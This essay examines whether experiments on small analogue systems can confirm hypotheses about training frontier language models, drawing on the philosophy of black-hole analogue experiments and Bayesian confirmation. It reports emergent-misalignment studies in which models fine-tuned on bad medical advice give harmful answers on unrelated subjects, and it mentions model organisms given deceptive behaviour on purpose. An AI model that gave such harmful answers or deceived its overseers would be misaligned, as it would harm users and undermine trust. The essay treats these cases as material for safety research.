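# Can small analogue systems confirm hypotheses about large language model training?

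## Why researchers experiment on small systems, and what it means to confirm a claim

A large language model is a computer program that has learned to produce text from an enormous number of examples. The most capable ones, known as frontier models, belong to a handful of companies, and almost nobody can retrain one to see what a change in its training would have done. So researchers experiment on a smaller system and draw a conclusion about the large model. Physicists reason in a similar way when they study fluids that trap sound in order to learn about black holes. In Quanta Magazine's *Can Analogies Reveal the Laws of Physics?*, the philosopher Stephan Hartmann asks the general question of when evidence from an experiment here supports a claim about a different system far away.

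In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (October 2026), Haseeb and Tahir further trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small chat model that anyone can download, on harmful medical advice. They then gave it 168 prompts on other subjects, eight times each, and had another model grade the 1,344 answers. The grader marked 360 (26.8%) as coherent but misaligned, meaning roughly that they made sense and were harmful. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that models with this kind of training give harmful answers about relationships, gender roles and politics. A copy that Haseeb and Tahir trained on benign medical advice gave no misaligned answers in 112 tries, but the prompts were different, so the two rates are not strictly comparable.

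Haseeb and Tahir confine their conclusions to this one model architecture. A reader might infer that a frontier model would change in the same way if trained on bad advice. A stronger claim is that this could happen even if bad advice were only a small part of the model's ordinary training data. Both claims concern models of a different size from other makers, and the stronger one also concerns a different stage of training.

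### How developers train a language model

A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple computing units joined by connections. Each connection has a numerical strength called a weight. The numbers that training adjusts are called parameters, and nearly all of them are weights. A model's "size" usually means how many parameters it has, and the Qwen model above has about three billion. During training, an algorithm compares the model's output with the examples and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error.

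The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, describes the stages of training. Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most data. In this stage, a language model learns to predict text from billions or trillions of examples. The resulting base model has learned a great deal about the world but does not yet behave like an assistant. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller, chosen dataset. Developers use it to turn a base model into a helpful assistant. Haseeb and Tahir used it to make an assistant give bad advice, and their medical run used about 6,350 examples, in 397 updates of 16 each.

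*Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) uses "training recipe" to mean everything a developer controls in training, including the network's design, the data and the random seeds. A hypothesis about training is then a hypothesis about what changing the recipe would do.

### How far frontier models are out of reach

The most obvious obstacle to experimenting on leading systems is cost. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that developing one from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and König and colleagues estimate that one frontier training run uses tens of thousands of specialised chips. At this scale, even the developers train a model only once, whereas a controlled experiment needs at least two runs, one with the change and one without, and preferably several of each because chance also affects the result.

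Secrecy is another reason researchers experiment on small systems. Companies routinely withhold their models' parameter counts, so an outsider cannot say how many times larger than three billion parameters the target is. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores developers out of 100 on what they disclose, found that the average had dropped from 58 to 40 in a year, and that companies were most opaque about training data, training compute and what happens to their models after release. The index also added new indicators and companies that year, so the two averages do not measure quite the same thing. Some of the hypotheses that matter most also concern future models, which nobody can experiment on yet.

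Still, a frontier model is much easier to access than a black hole. Anyone with an account can question a released model and record how it behaves. Its developer can also inspect the weights, observe the computation and fine-tune the model. For *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, one of the company's large commercial models, on bad advice. *Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o* (2024) had announced that paying developers could fine-tune the model too. OpenAI is now withdrawing that service, which it closed in May 2026 to organisations that had never used it and in July to those that had not recently run a fine-tuned model. Outsiders can inspect and fine-tune open-weight models, whose makers publish the weights, but those makers commonly don't disclose the mix of pretraining data.

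*On the Limits of Experimental Knowledge* (Evans and Thébault, 2019) distinguishes phenomena that scientists can both influence and observe, phenomena that they can only observe, such as a merger of two black holes, and phenomena that they can neither influence nor observe. Frontier models provide examples of all three. A developer can influence and observe a current model's response to fine-tuning. The model's pretraining is over, so researchers can study the traces it left in the model's behaviour but cannot rerun it with one ingredient changed. They cannot yet influence or observe next year's model.

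That last point affects whether the physicists' debate applies here at all. *What we cannot learn from analogue experiments* (Crowther, Linnemann and Wüthrich, 2018) argues that an analogue experiment differs from an ordinary one because scientists cannot access the system they care about under the conditions that would show whether it really is the same kind of system as the one they test. If they gained access and the likeness held up, the experiment would become a conventional one. Fine-tuning a small model to learn what fine-tuning does to GPT-4o was therefore an analogue experiment for most people, though OpenAI could have experimented on GPT-4o directly. Fine-tuning a small model to learn what one batch of documents did during a frontier model's pretraining is an analogue experiment for practically everyone.

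### Source and target

The source is the system studied in the laboratory, and the target is the system the conclusion is about. In an example from Evans and Thébault, geophysicists want to know how well the iron in the Earth's core (the target) conducts heat, so they squeeze a sample of iron (the source) between diamonds and heat it with lasers until it reaches the pressure and temperature of a planetary core. The experiment has internal validity if it yields knowledge of the sample, and external validity if it yields knowledge of the core. A careful experiment can have internal validity without external validity.

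König and colleagues write the same distinction in symbols for language models. Let $\psi$ be a training recipe, $a$ a change to it, and $y$ the outcome of interest. The effect of the change is

$$\tau(a, y; \psi) = \mathbb{E}[y(a) \mid \psi] - \mathbb{E}[y(\emptyset) \mid \psi],$$

the average outcome with the change minus the average outcome without it. In the opening case $a$ is the training on bad medical advice and $y$ is the share of misaligned answers. The symbol $\psi$ after the semicolon matters most here, because it makes every effect an effect *for a given recipe*. A source experiment measures the effect for some other recipe $\psi'$, and external validity is a matter of how far the two effects differ.

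A second kind of gap can exist even when source and target are the same model. König and colleagues call it a failure of construct validity, meaning that the experimenter changed or measured something other than what the question was about. For instance, privacy researchers often want to know how much private text a model retains from pretraining, and they test this by fine-tuning a model on private text. Fine-tuning usually repeats the same examples several times, while pretraining tends to show each one once and the effect of early examples fades, so the fine-tuning experiment overstates how much is retained from pretraining. The bolder conclusion from the opening case, about bad advice scattered through pretraining data, must hold across this gap as well as the gap in size.

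### Two meanings of "confirm"

Philosophers use "confirmed" in a weaker sense than ordinary speakers, who mean that a claim is settled. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two senses of confirmation. Confirmation as firmness means that the evidence $E$ leaves the hypothesis $H$ more likely than not, $P(H \mid E) > 1/2$. Confirmation as relevance means that the evidence makes the hypothesis more likely than it was, $P(H \mid E) > P(H)$. The dispute over analogue experiments is about relevance. Crowther and colleagues deny that such experiments confirm anything about their targets, which means the results shouldn't raise anyone's confidence in a hypothesis about the target at all.

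The encyclopedia illustrates the difference with a test for a rare disease. To put numbers on its example, suppose that one person in 1,000 has the disease, and that the test catches every case but also gives a false alarm for 5% of healthy people. A positive result raises the probability of disease from 0.1% to about 2%. The result therefore confirms the disease in the relevance sense, even though the patient still has about a 98% chance of being healthy. How much it confirms the disease depends on the measure. The difference between the two probabilities is less than two percentage points, but the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the result is with the disease and without it, is 20. Similarly, an experiment on a small system can confirm, in the relevance sense, that frontier models will do the same, yet give very little reason to expect that they will.

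The relevance sense has a consequence that researchers can use as a check on themselves. The probability of a hypothesis before the experiment is an average of its probabilities after each possible result:

$$P(H) = P(E)\,P(H \mid E) + P(\neg E)\,P(H \mid \neg E).$$

If one result would raise the estimated probability that a hypothesis is true, the opposite result would have to lower it. If the three-billion-parameter model had behaved well, someone might have said "it is just too small to show the effect" and left their estimate for frontier models unchanged. That person cannot consistently raise the estimate when the small model misbehaves. The two changes need not be equal, though. If nearly everyone expected the small model to behave well, good behaviour would have lowered the estimate only slightly, and misbehaviour can raise it a lot.

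### Understanding is something else

An experiment can also be valuable because it helps people understand something. In *Analogue Quantum Simulation* (2017), Hangleiter, Carolan and Thébault adopt the view that a scientist understands a phenomenon through a scientific model, such as a set of equations, when the model explains the phenomenon and the scientist grasps the model. They distinguish how-actually understanding, which requires a true explanation, from how-possibly understanding, which requires only an explanation that could have been true.

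Their example of the weaker sort is the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregated housing, which places residents on a checkerboard and describes them only by skin colour. It shows how segregation *could* arise, but its assumptions are much too unrealistic to explain the segregation of Chicago in 1968. The Heisenberg model of magnetism, by contrast, rests on realistic assumptions about how atoms behave and may well explain how real magnets work.

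Understanding and confirmation can each occur without the other. The checkerboard gives insight but no evidence about Chicago. A positive disease test is evidence that a patient has the disease, but it doesn't explain why. Likewise, the 26.8% figure does not by itself explain why bad medical advice should spoil a model's answers about politics.

### Three kinds of small system

**Toy networks** are very small neural networks that researchers train on an artificial task, such as arithmetic on a clock face. Researchers use them because one person can understand how the whole network works. A toy network has little in common with a frontier model beyond the general method of training.

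König and colleagues define **proxy models** as models trained with the large model's recipe but far less computing power, often by orders of magnitude. They imagine a one-billion-parameter model standing in for one with 90 billion. The proxy and the large model differ mainly in scale, at least in principle.

**Model organisms** take their name from biology, where researchers feed a substance to rats to learn whether it causes cancer in humans. Trott, in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, thinks that many difficulties in research on language models are also about how far one may extrapolate. In AI safety, a model organism is a model that researchers have deliberately given a fault in order to study it. For example, *How to train your model organism* (2026) recounts that Hubinger and colleagues installed deceptive behaviour in language models in 2024 and then tested whether it persisted.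 The bad medical adviser is also a model organism, but it is not a proxy for any frontier model, because nobody scaled down a frontier model's recipe to make it. A model organism does not have to be small. OpenAI made one by training GPT-4o on bad advice.

### Three strengths of claim

People who argue over whether a small experiment "generalises" often have different claims in mind. Three are worth keeping apart.

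1. *Possibility:* this can happen in some language model.
2. *Mechanism:* it happens in the target by this process.
3. *Forecast:* it will happen in that frontier model, at about this rate.

A claim that something can happen in language models needs the least evidence. One sound experiment on one language model establishes it without extrapolation. For example, the model trained to give bad medical advice shows that narrow training can cause broad harm. An experiment on a toy network may not establish even this kind of claim, because a toy network is usually not a language model.

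A claim about a mechanism must be about something that the source and target could share. Haseeb and Tahir traced part of the misbehaviour to a few attention heads, components that move information between words, at particular positions in a 36-layer network. A larger network with a different design has no head that counts as the same one. A claim that applies to both networks must be more general, perhaps about the kind of information such heads pass along, and researchers then need evidence for that more general claim.

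Forecasts require the most of a small system, because a number measured on it has to hold for a much larger model. Here the rate varies with the prompts even within the small model. The medical model gave misaligned answers 26.8% of the time on the 168 prompts and 38.9% of the time on the nine prompts that Haseeb and Tahir used for a later test. To turn a rate measured on a three-billion-parameter model into a testable forecast for a frontier model, researchers would have to specify the prompts, the grader and the fine-tuning data.

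## The argument that analogue experiments can confirm

A misbehaviour rate from a three-billion-parameter model is evidence about a frontier model only if something connects the two models. Philosophers have worked out what such a connection could be in most detail for the radiation that black holes should emit, which is even harder to study directly than a frontier model.

### Black holes and waterfalls

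In 1975 the physicist Stephen Hawking calculated that black holes should glow faintly. He combined the quantum theory of matter with Einstein's theory of gravity and found that a black hole should radiate like a warm body, at a temperature

$$T = \frac{\hbar\kappa}{2\pi},$$

where $\hbar$ is the reduced Planck constant and $\kappa$ is the surface gravity, roughly how hard the hole pulls at its horizon, the boundary that light cannot cross outwards. (The formula uses units in which the speed of light and Boltzmann's constant equal 1.) Almost every theoretical physicist believes in Hawking radiation, but nobody has detected it from a black hole. Thébault (2016), in *What Can We Learn From Analogue Experiments?*, explains that for a black hole with the Sun's mass the temperature is about a hundred million times lower than that of the cosmic microwave background, the leftover warmth of the early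 universe that fills the sky. The background drowns the signal.

In 1981 William Unruh found a system that could stand in for a black hole. *Dumb Holes and Bayesian Confirmation* (Hartmann, Dardashti and colleagues, 2017) illustrates it with a fish that yells as it goes over a waterfall. If the water comes to fall faster than sound travels through it, there is a line past which the yells can't get back upstream. That line is a horizon for sound, and physicists call such a system a dumb hole, with "dumb" meaning mute.

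The equations are also alike. In suitable coordinates, the equation for a wave near a black hole contains the term $c^2 - v_{\text{esc}}^2$, where $c$ is the speed of light and $v_{\text{esc}}$ is the speed an object would need to escape from that distance. The equation for sound in a moving fluid has $c_s^2 - v^2$ in the same place, where $c_s$ is the speed of sound and $v$ is the speed of the flow. Each term reaches zero at the horizon. Unruh showed that Hawking's reasoning also applies to sound in the fluid, so a dumb hole should emit faint sound with a thermal spectrum.

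Experimenters have since looked for the effect in water waves and in Bose-Einstein condensates, gases so cold that they behave as a single quantum fluid. Jeff Steinhauer reported the quantum version of the effect in a condensate at the Technion in Israel in 2016. In *Hawking Radiation and Analogue Experiments*, Dardashti, Hartmann and colleagues (2019) judged that no one had yet demonstrated the whole phenomenon repeatedly and without dispute. They also quote physicists who disagreed about what a success would mean. Steinhauer spoke of experimental confirmation of Hawking's prediction, while Daniel Harlow thought that such experiments "won't teach us anything about black holes".

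### The trouble with very short waves

The whole argument for confirmation depends on a weakness in Hawking's calculation. Gravity exponentially stretches radiation on its way out from near the horizon, so a wave that arrives far away with an ordinary wavelength must have started out far shorter than the Planck length of $10^{-35}$ metres, the scale at which physicists expect Einstein's smooth space to break down. Gryb, Palacios and Thébault (2018), in *On the Universality of Hawking Radiation*, repeat Unruh's estimate that, to explain the radiation just one second after a black hole of the Sun's mass forms, the calculation needs waves with $e^{100{,}000}$ times the energy of the whole universe. It therefore uses the theory outside the range where physicists trust it, which is known as the trans-Planckian problem.

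The fluid calculation has the same flaw. When the sound is traced back to the horizon, its wavelengths become shorter than the gaps between molecules, and the equations, which assume a smooth fluid, no longer apply. But here an experimenter can check whether the thermal sound appears. If it does, the prediction holds despite this breakdown, at least in that fluid.

In 2005 Unruh and Ralf Schützhold asked how much such a breakdown matters in general. They changed the rule that links a wave's frequency to its wavelength, so that very short waves no longer behaved as the simple theory requires, and used this change to represent a wide range of unknown effects. Under certain conditions, the radiation was the same to a first approximation for black holes and fluids. This is a universality argument, which gives a reason to think that a behaviour does not depend on the details in which source and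 target differ. *What is so special about analogue simulations?* (2022) objects that the result helps only someone who already has evidence that black holes meet those conditions, which invites a charge of circularity.

### Why matching equations are not enough

Scientists often reason by analogy. Thébault gives the example of the pharmacologist Schaumann, who noticed in 1934 that the drug meperidine made the tails of mice curl into an S, an effect previously seen only with morphine. The two drugs were also chemically similar. Schaumann guessed that meperidine would be a narcotic in humans, and he was right. Even so, most philosophers think that such an argument only makes its conclusion worth investigating. The philosopher Paul Bartha argues that the scientist already knows the similarities, so restating them cannot make the conclusion more probable.

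Bartha's reason does not apply to dumb holes, because an experiment on one produces a new result. But that result is about a fluid, and the shared equations are not enough to make it evidence about a black hole. A weight on a spring and a current in a circuit can obey the same equation, but the point at which the spring snaps does not help predict when the circuit burns out. Physicists already agree that Hawking's equations match Unruh's. They want to know whether the black hole still obeys those equations when the waves get very short.

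In *Confirmation via Analogue Simulation* (2014), Dardashti, Thebault and Winsberg argued that experiments on dumb holes could confirm Hawking radiation in black holes, provided that the counterpart effect appears in diverse kinds of dumb hole and a universality argument links them to black holes. Their 2019 paper with Hartmann expresses this argument in terms of probabilities.

### The Bayesian model

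The model has four statements, each either true or false:

- $M$: Hawking's modelling framework describes black holes adequately.
- $A$: the corresponding framework describes the source, say a condensate, adequately.
- $E$: the experiment on the source detects the effect.
- $X$: very high-frequency physics makes no significant difference to Hawking radiation, in any of these systems.

Suppose first that nobody has thought of $X$. $M$ depends on assumptions about black holes, and $A$ depends on separate assumptions about condensates. $E$ is evidence for $A$, but nothing connects $A$ with $M$, so $P(M \mid E) = P(M)$. Strictly speaking, any two systems share some assumptions, such as the number of dimensions of space. But physicists are so sure of these that a successful experiment can hardly make them surer, so the shared assumptions give $E$ hardly any way to support $M$.

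$X$ is different because it is both shared and in doubt. Dardashti and colleagues argue that its probability is not very low, because of the Unruh and Schützhold result, and not very high, because of the trans-Planckian problem. They add that $X$ makes both $M$ and $A$ more likely, and that $E$ is more likely if $A$ is true. Given $X$, the source and the target have no further connection.

Now the experiment can bear on the black hole in two steps. Write $x$ for $P(X)$, $m_x$ for $P(M \mid X)$ and $m_{\neg x}$ for $P(M \mid \neg X)$, and let $\alpha = P(E \mid X)$ and $\beta = P(E \mid \neg X)$. By Bayes' theorem, a successful experiment changes the probability of $X$ to

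$$P(X \mid E) = \frac{x\alpha}{x\alpha + (1-x)\beta}.$$

The probability of $M$ is an average of $m_x$ and $m_{\neg x}$, weighted by how likely $X$ is, so it rises along with $X$. The gain is

$$P(M \mid E) - P(M) = \frac{x(1-x)}{x\alpha + (1-x)\beta}\,(\alpha - \beta)\,(m_x - m_{\neg x}).$$

The factor $\alpha - \beta$ is how much more likely $A$ is with $X$ than without it, multiplied by how much more likely $E$ is with $A$ than without it. If either difference is zero, so is the gain. The gain is also zero if $x$ is 0 or 1, since someone already certain about $X$ cannot learn anything about it. In every other case the gain is positive, which is the paper's first theorem.

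The formula does not include the matching equations, as Dardashti and colleagues accept. In their view, physicists can use the match to identify which quantity in the fluid corresponds to Hawking radiation, and it suggests that a universality argument might exist, but it does not itself transfer any support from the fluid to black holes. This matters for language models because researchers usually have no matching equations for the small system and the large model.

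The first theorem is not much of an achievement by itself either, as they say. Once someone accepts a doubtful assumption that favours both systems, success in one unsurprisingly raises the probability of success in the other. The dispute is over whether anyone is entitled to accept that assumption. The formula is useful mainly for showing how much support an experiment could give to someone who accepts it.

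### A worked case

Suppose, for illustration, that $X$ has probability 0.6. The black hole model is adequate ($M$) with probability 0.8 if $X$ is true and 0.2 if it is false. The experiment succeeds with probability 0.8 if $X$ is true and 0.4 if it is false. Before any experiment, $P(M) = 0.6 \times 0.8 + 0.4 \times 0.2 = 0.56$. One success doubles the odds on $X$, because success is twice as likely if $X$ is true, and a success in each further kind of source doubles them again.

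| Successful sources | $P(X)$ | $P(M)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| No limit on number | approaches 1 | approaches 0.80 |

Had the first experiment failed, the same reasoning would have lowered $P(M)$ from 0.56 to 0.40.

The second theorem is that each additional success raises $P(M)$, but the total gain can never exceed

$$(1-x)(m_x - m_{\neg x}),$$

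here $0.4 \times 0.6 = 0.24$. The ceiling exists because the experiments can only make people sure of $X$, and a black hole might still depart from Hawking's equations for some reason of its own. In this example that has a probability of 0.2, which no number of fluids can reduce. Dardashti and colleagues calculate, for a similar case, that confidence gets close to the ceiling after only three or four successes if $X$ starts out above 0.5. They conclude that even an enormous range of dumb holes would probably not settle the matter.

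The ceiling can also be very low. If $X$ matters less to the target, so that $M$ has a probability of 0.6 with it and 0.5 without it, and everything else stays the same, $P(M)$ still starts at 0.56. But an unlimited supply of successful experiments can raise it only to 0.60, even though each one still confirms $M$ in the relevance sense.

The table also assumes that the sources are independent given $X$, meaning that once we know whether $X$ is true, success in one kind of source doesn't change the probability of success in another. This assumption can fail when sources have something else in common, as small language models built from the same base model do. A second success may then add less support for $X$ than the table shows.

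### Which sources teach the most

Dardashti and colleagues conclude from the third theorem that the more confident physicists already are in their model of the source, the less they learn about the target from a successful experiment. Physicists understand the microscopic physics of Bose-Einstein condensates better than that of superfluid helium-3, so a dumb hole made of helium-3 should be more informative about black holes than one made of a condensate.

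This is true of some ways of becoming more confident in $A$, but not all. For simplicity, suppose the experiment shows without error whether $A$ is true. The numbers above then give $A$ a probability of 0.64. Now suppose this rises to 0.76 because physicists learn that the source would probably behave as predicted even if $X$ were false, so that $P(A \mid \neg X)$ goes from 0.4 to 0.7. A success then raises $M$ only from 0.56 to 0.58. It is uninformative because the source would probably have succeeded whether or not the shared assumption $X$ was true. But the probability of $A$ could also reach 0.76 because $P(A \mid X)$ goes from 0.8 to 1. In that case a success raises $M$ to 0.67, which is more than the 0.65 it reaches with the original numbers. The published proof adds together the effects of three ways in which confidence in $A$ might grow, and only this one works in the opposite direction.

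### How good a universality argument is

The discussion so far assumes that there is a respectable argument for $X$. Gryb and colleagues compare the arguments for Hawking radiation with the best such arguments in physics, which concern matter near a critical point, such as the temperature and pressure at which a liquid and its vapour become indistinguishable. Near critical points, materials as different as fluids and magnets behave in the same way. Kenneth Wilson's theory from the 1970s explains that this happens because most microscopic details stop mattering at larger and larger scales.

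They distinguish the robustness of a behaviour from its universality, either of which such an argument can establish. A behaviour is robust if it survives changes to the microscopic details within one type of system, and universal if it also appears in other types of system. They also ask whether the argument applies to realistic systems and not just idealised ones, how many measurable quantities it covers, and whether experiments support it. They give the most weight to their last criterion, integration, which requires the explanations of robustness and universality to fit together.

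Wilson's arguments do well on all of this, but those for Hawking radiation do not. The ones that establish a lot of robustness establish little universality, and vice versa. Even in the case that started the debate, then, the argument for $X$ is much weaker than the best such arguments in physics. The Bayesian model still works, since it needs only a middling probability for $X$, but a number like 0.6 becomes hard to defend against someone who prefers 0.3.

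### What could play the part of X for neural networks

In the case of the bad medical adviser, $E$ is the small model's misbehaviour on unrelated subjects, and $M$ is the hypothesis that a frontier model with the same fine-tuning would misbehave too. $X$ would have to be something like the claim that whether training on bad advice about one subject worsens answers on others does not depend on a model's size, architecture or earlier training. A different hypothesis about training would need a different $X$.

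*Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (Qiu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) reports training behaviour that is much the same across model sizes. The researchers trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, with about 10 to 80 million parameters to predict chess moves and the contents of small images. They tracked the loss, a measure of prediction error, during training. Larger models train for longer and end with a lower loss, so the raw curves differ. The researchers subtracted an estimate of the loss that no amount of training could remove, then rescaled each curve so that training length and final loss both equalled 1. The rescaled curves matched almost exactly. When the learning rate (the size of the training steps) shrank towards the end of training, the differences between model sizes became smaller than the random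 differences between runs of the same model.

They also have a partial derivation. Suppose that the loss after $t$ units of training, for a model with $p$ parameters, is

$$L(t,p) = L_0 + t^{-\mu} + p^{-\nu},$$

where $L_0$ is the part that cannot be removed and $\mu$ and $\nu$ are constants. The most economical use of computing power keeps the second and third terms in a fixed ratio, $t^{-\mu} = r\,p^{-\nu}$ with $r = \nu/\mu$. At a fraction $s$ of the way through training, the rescaled loss is then

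$$\frac{r\,s^{-\mu} + 1}{r + 1},$$

and $p$ has dropped out. This has the form of a universality argument: it gives a reason why size should make no difference to the shape of the curve, and it states the conditions. One condition is that the training length grows with model size in the right proportion, and when the researchers deliberately got this wrong, the curves came apart. The starting formula is an empirical regularity, though, and the derivation takes it as given.

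Later work has extended the finding to much larger models. Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling with Collapse*, obtained matching curves in a family of language models with 300 million to 3.9 billion parameters by keeping fixed the amount of text per parameter and the way the optimiser averages its updates. Meta's Llama-2 models were trained without keeping these fixed, and their curves do not match. Bu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Universal scaling law*, found similar regularity in some benchmark scores and in the overall size of the weights. They also forecast the final loss of a Microsoft model with 2.8 trillion parameters to within 0.3%, using much smaller models trained by a matched recipe. The forecast also used the first three of the large model's 95 recorded checkpoints and a formula for final loss that Microsoft had fitted.

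For loss curves, the evidence comes close to what Dardashti and colleagues ask for, with a derivation that is valid under stated conditions and successes at many sizes. But Gryb and colleagues ask how many quantities an argument covers, and that is a problem here because none of these papers tests whether a model starts giving harmful relationship advice after training on bad medical advice. Two models could have loss curves of the same shape and still differ in whether they do this.

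A more ambitious programme might eventually cover more. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) argues that a "mechanics" of training is emerging, partly on the evidence that different networks come to resemble one another. Image generators with different architectures can produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise, and the internal representations of language models and vision models grow more alike as the models improve. How alike they look depends heavily on the measure of similarity, and the paper lists the right choice of measure as an open problem. The problem matters, according to the paper, because a precise account of what networks share would give researchers confidence that a theory developed for one model transfers to others. Such an account would be an argument for $X$, but nobody has one yet.

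The closest parallel in the paper to the Unruh and Schützhold result is the Discretization Hypothesis, Simon and colleagues' name for the belief that practical networks are noisy, finite approximations to an infinitely large one. If it is true, small and large networks resemble each other because both approximate the same infinite network. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has made the hypothesis precise or proved it. Even if someone does, it would favour large networks over small ones as sources, because the approximation gets worse as the network shrinks. They expect their theory to break down in many cases that are small-scale, handcrafted or otherwise special, which describes most toy networks and many model organisms.

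## The objections, and the view that analogue experiments give only understanding

Suppose someone found a good argument for a claim about neural networks, for example that the spread of harm from one subject to others does not depend on a model's size. A sceptic could still ask how anyone knows that the argument's assumptions hold in a frontier model. Black hole physicists have had the same worry for years. Quanta Magazine reported that many of them give no weight to the comparison with fluids, because nobody knows whether Hawking's mathematics describes real black holes.

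### The charge of begging the question

Crowther and colleagues turned this worry into an argument. They begin with the reasoning that Dardashti, Thebault and Winsberg proposed in 2014, before anyone had expressed it in probabilities. Simplified, it has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The fluid equations describe the fluid well enough.
2. Hawking's equations describe black holes well enough.
3. The two sets of equations have the same form.
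4. The fluid radiates in the experiment.
5. Therefore black holes radiate.

Physicists can check every premise here except the one about black holes, and that premise makes the others unnecessary. Hawking's equations entail that black holes radiate, so anyone who assumes the equations describe black holes well enough, even for extremely short waves, has accepted the conclusion before the experiment begins.

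A universality argument helps only if real black holes meet its conditions. One of the four conditions in Unruh and Schützhold's argument is that nature has a preferred frame of reference at tiny scales. Such a frame would break a symmetry of relativity, and Crowther and colleagues point out that evidence from ordinary experiments makes this unlikely. Another universality argument might avoid this problem, but physicists would still have to check whether black holes meet its conditions.

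Crowther and colleagues think the debate has confused the claim that anything our current black hole theory accurately describes will radiate with the claim that the black holes in the sky radiate. In their view, experiments on fluids can support only the first claim.

The same confusion can arise with the bad medical adviser. Perhaps the small model misbehaves because the training strengthened a general tendency to give harmful answers. The experiment might then support the claim that any network with such a tendency will misbehave after such training, but it cannot show whether a particular frontier model has that tendency.

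### Whether a middling probability is enough

The Bayesian model of Dardashti and colleagues seems to escape the charge of circularity, because it does not assume that Hawking's equations are right. It only requires $X$ to have a probability between 0 and 1. Evans and Thébault use this point to defend the argument. They call an argument premise-circular if its conclusion is among its premises, and someone whose confidence in the black hole model rises from 56% to 65% has not assumed that the model is true. We cannot learn about a hypothesis unless we first give it some chance of being true. A person who has seen a white raven gives "all ravens are black" a probability of zero, and no number of black ravens can raise it. If giving a hypothesis a non-zero starting probability begged the question, every inductive argument in science would beg the question too.

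This is a good answer to the charge of literal circularity. But Crowther and colleagues also object to the Bayesian model connecting $X$ to the black hole in the first place. They illustrate this with an example from the philosophy of mind. A functionalist gives a probability of 0.75 to the claim that anything with the right functional organisation is conscious, and a dualist gives it 0.01. Both then observe thousands of conscious humans. On the Bayesian model, both should become more confident that a quite different system with that organisation, such as the population of China as a whole, is conscious too. The dualist will protest that observing humans could not settle whether such a system is conscious.

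Paul Bartha gives a cleaner example in *Prospects for Analogue Confirmation* (2022). Someone tosses a coin out of sight. If it lands heads, they put a coin biased towards heads in each of two boxes. If it lands tails, both boxes get coins biased towards tails. They take one box away. You toss the coin from the remaining box and get heads, which is evidence that the missing coin also favours heads. Every assumption of the Bayesian model holds. But the evidence bears on the missing coin only because a single toss decided what went into both boxes. If a separate toss had decided each box, your result would be no evidence about the missing coin, and you couldn't find out which procedure the person had followed by tossing the remaining coin, however many times you tossed it.

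An experiment can confirm $X$ without providing any evidence about black holes, though the wording of $X$ makes this easy to overlook. $X$ is the claim that very high-frequency physics makes no significant difference in *any* of these systems, so it can be split into a claim about fluids, $X_f$, and a claim about black holes, $X_b$. Suppose that each has a probability of 1/2 and that they are independent, so $X$ has a probability of 1/4. An experiment that makes $X_f$ certain confirms $X$ by raising its probability to 1/2, but the probability of $X_b$ remains 1/2.

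The formula for the gain in $P(M)$ would wrongly show an increase here, because it applies only when the fluid and the black hole have no further connection once we know whether $X$ is true. In this example they are still connected, because if $X$ is false and the fluid is not the exception, the black hole must be. The Bayesian argument therefore works only if $X$ has a middling probability and is also something like the single toss, one fact on which both systems depend.

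The claim "Training on bad advice about one subject worsens answers on others, whatever the model's size" can be read in the same two ways. It could describe one fact about how this kind of training works in all such networks. It could also be shorthand for a list of separate facts about models with 3 billion parameters, 30 billion, 300 billion and so on, in which case evidence for the first item does not support the rest.

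### Starting probabilities that more data cannot correct

The Bayesian reply thus moves the dispute to the starting probabilities, or priors. Linnemann and Wüthrich (2026) discuss this dispute in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*. People with different priors usually come to agree as data accumulate, but with analogue experiments this happens only partly.

Two physicists could both start with the worked case's probabilities of 0.6 for $X$ and 0.56 for the black hole model. If one also accepts the case's other numbers, an unlimited number of successful fluid experiments would raise this physicist's probability for the model to 0.80. If the other thinks $X$ is irrelevant to black holes, this physicist would stay at 0.56. Testing more fluids cannot resolve their disagreement, because the experiments are evidence about whether $X$ is true, and the physicists disagree about what its truth would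 imply for black holes.

The prior for $X$ itself is less of a problem. If the first physicist had started with 0.3 instead of 0.6, one successful experiment would have raised $P(M)$ from 0.38 to 0.48 instead of from 0.56 to 0.65. The final probabilities differ a good deal, but the gains are nearly the same. Linnemann and Wüthrich object to the sensitivity to both priors, but the sensitivity to the link, $P(M \mid X) - P(M \mid \neg X)$, seems much more serious.

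Linnemann and Wüthrich also compare analogue experiments with how physicists handle priors in gravitational-wave research. In July 2017 detectors picked up a merger of two black holes. An early analysis used default priors, which assume very little, and appeared to rule out a net spin of zero along the axis of the orbit. Later researchers based the prior on the whole catalogue of mergers, and zero could no longer be ruled out. The estimated mass of the heavier black hole also fell, from 45 to 38 times the mass of the Sun. When a result depends this much on the prior, physicists see a need for more data. Linnemann and Wüthrich conclude that a rise in probability is necessary for confirmation but not sufficient. They argue that scientists must also be confident in their priors, and that the more a result depends on the priors, the more confidence is needed.

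This is a stricter use of "confirmation" than the relevance sense, in which any rise in probability is enough, so part of the disagreement with Dardashti and colleagues is about what the word means. The rest is about where confidence in the link could come from. Linnemann and Wüthrich pose a dilemma. If physicists base the link on speculative theory, they cannot be confident in it. If they base it on a well-established theory of what happens at tiny scales, that theory already implies that black holes radiate, so the fluid experiment adds nothing. Linnemann and Wüthrich discuss a way out from the philosopher Grace Field's work, gathering evidence for the universality argument without first establishing the full theory, but they doubt that anyone could do this without either knowing the small-scale physics or testing the black hole directly.

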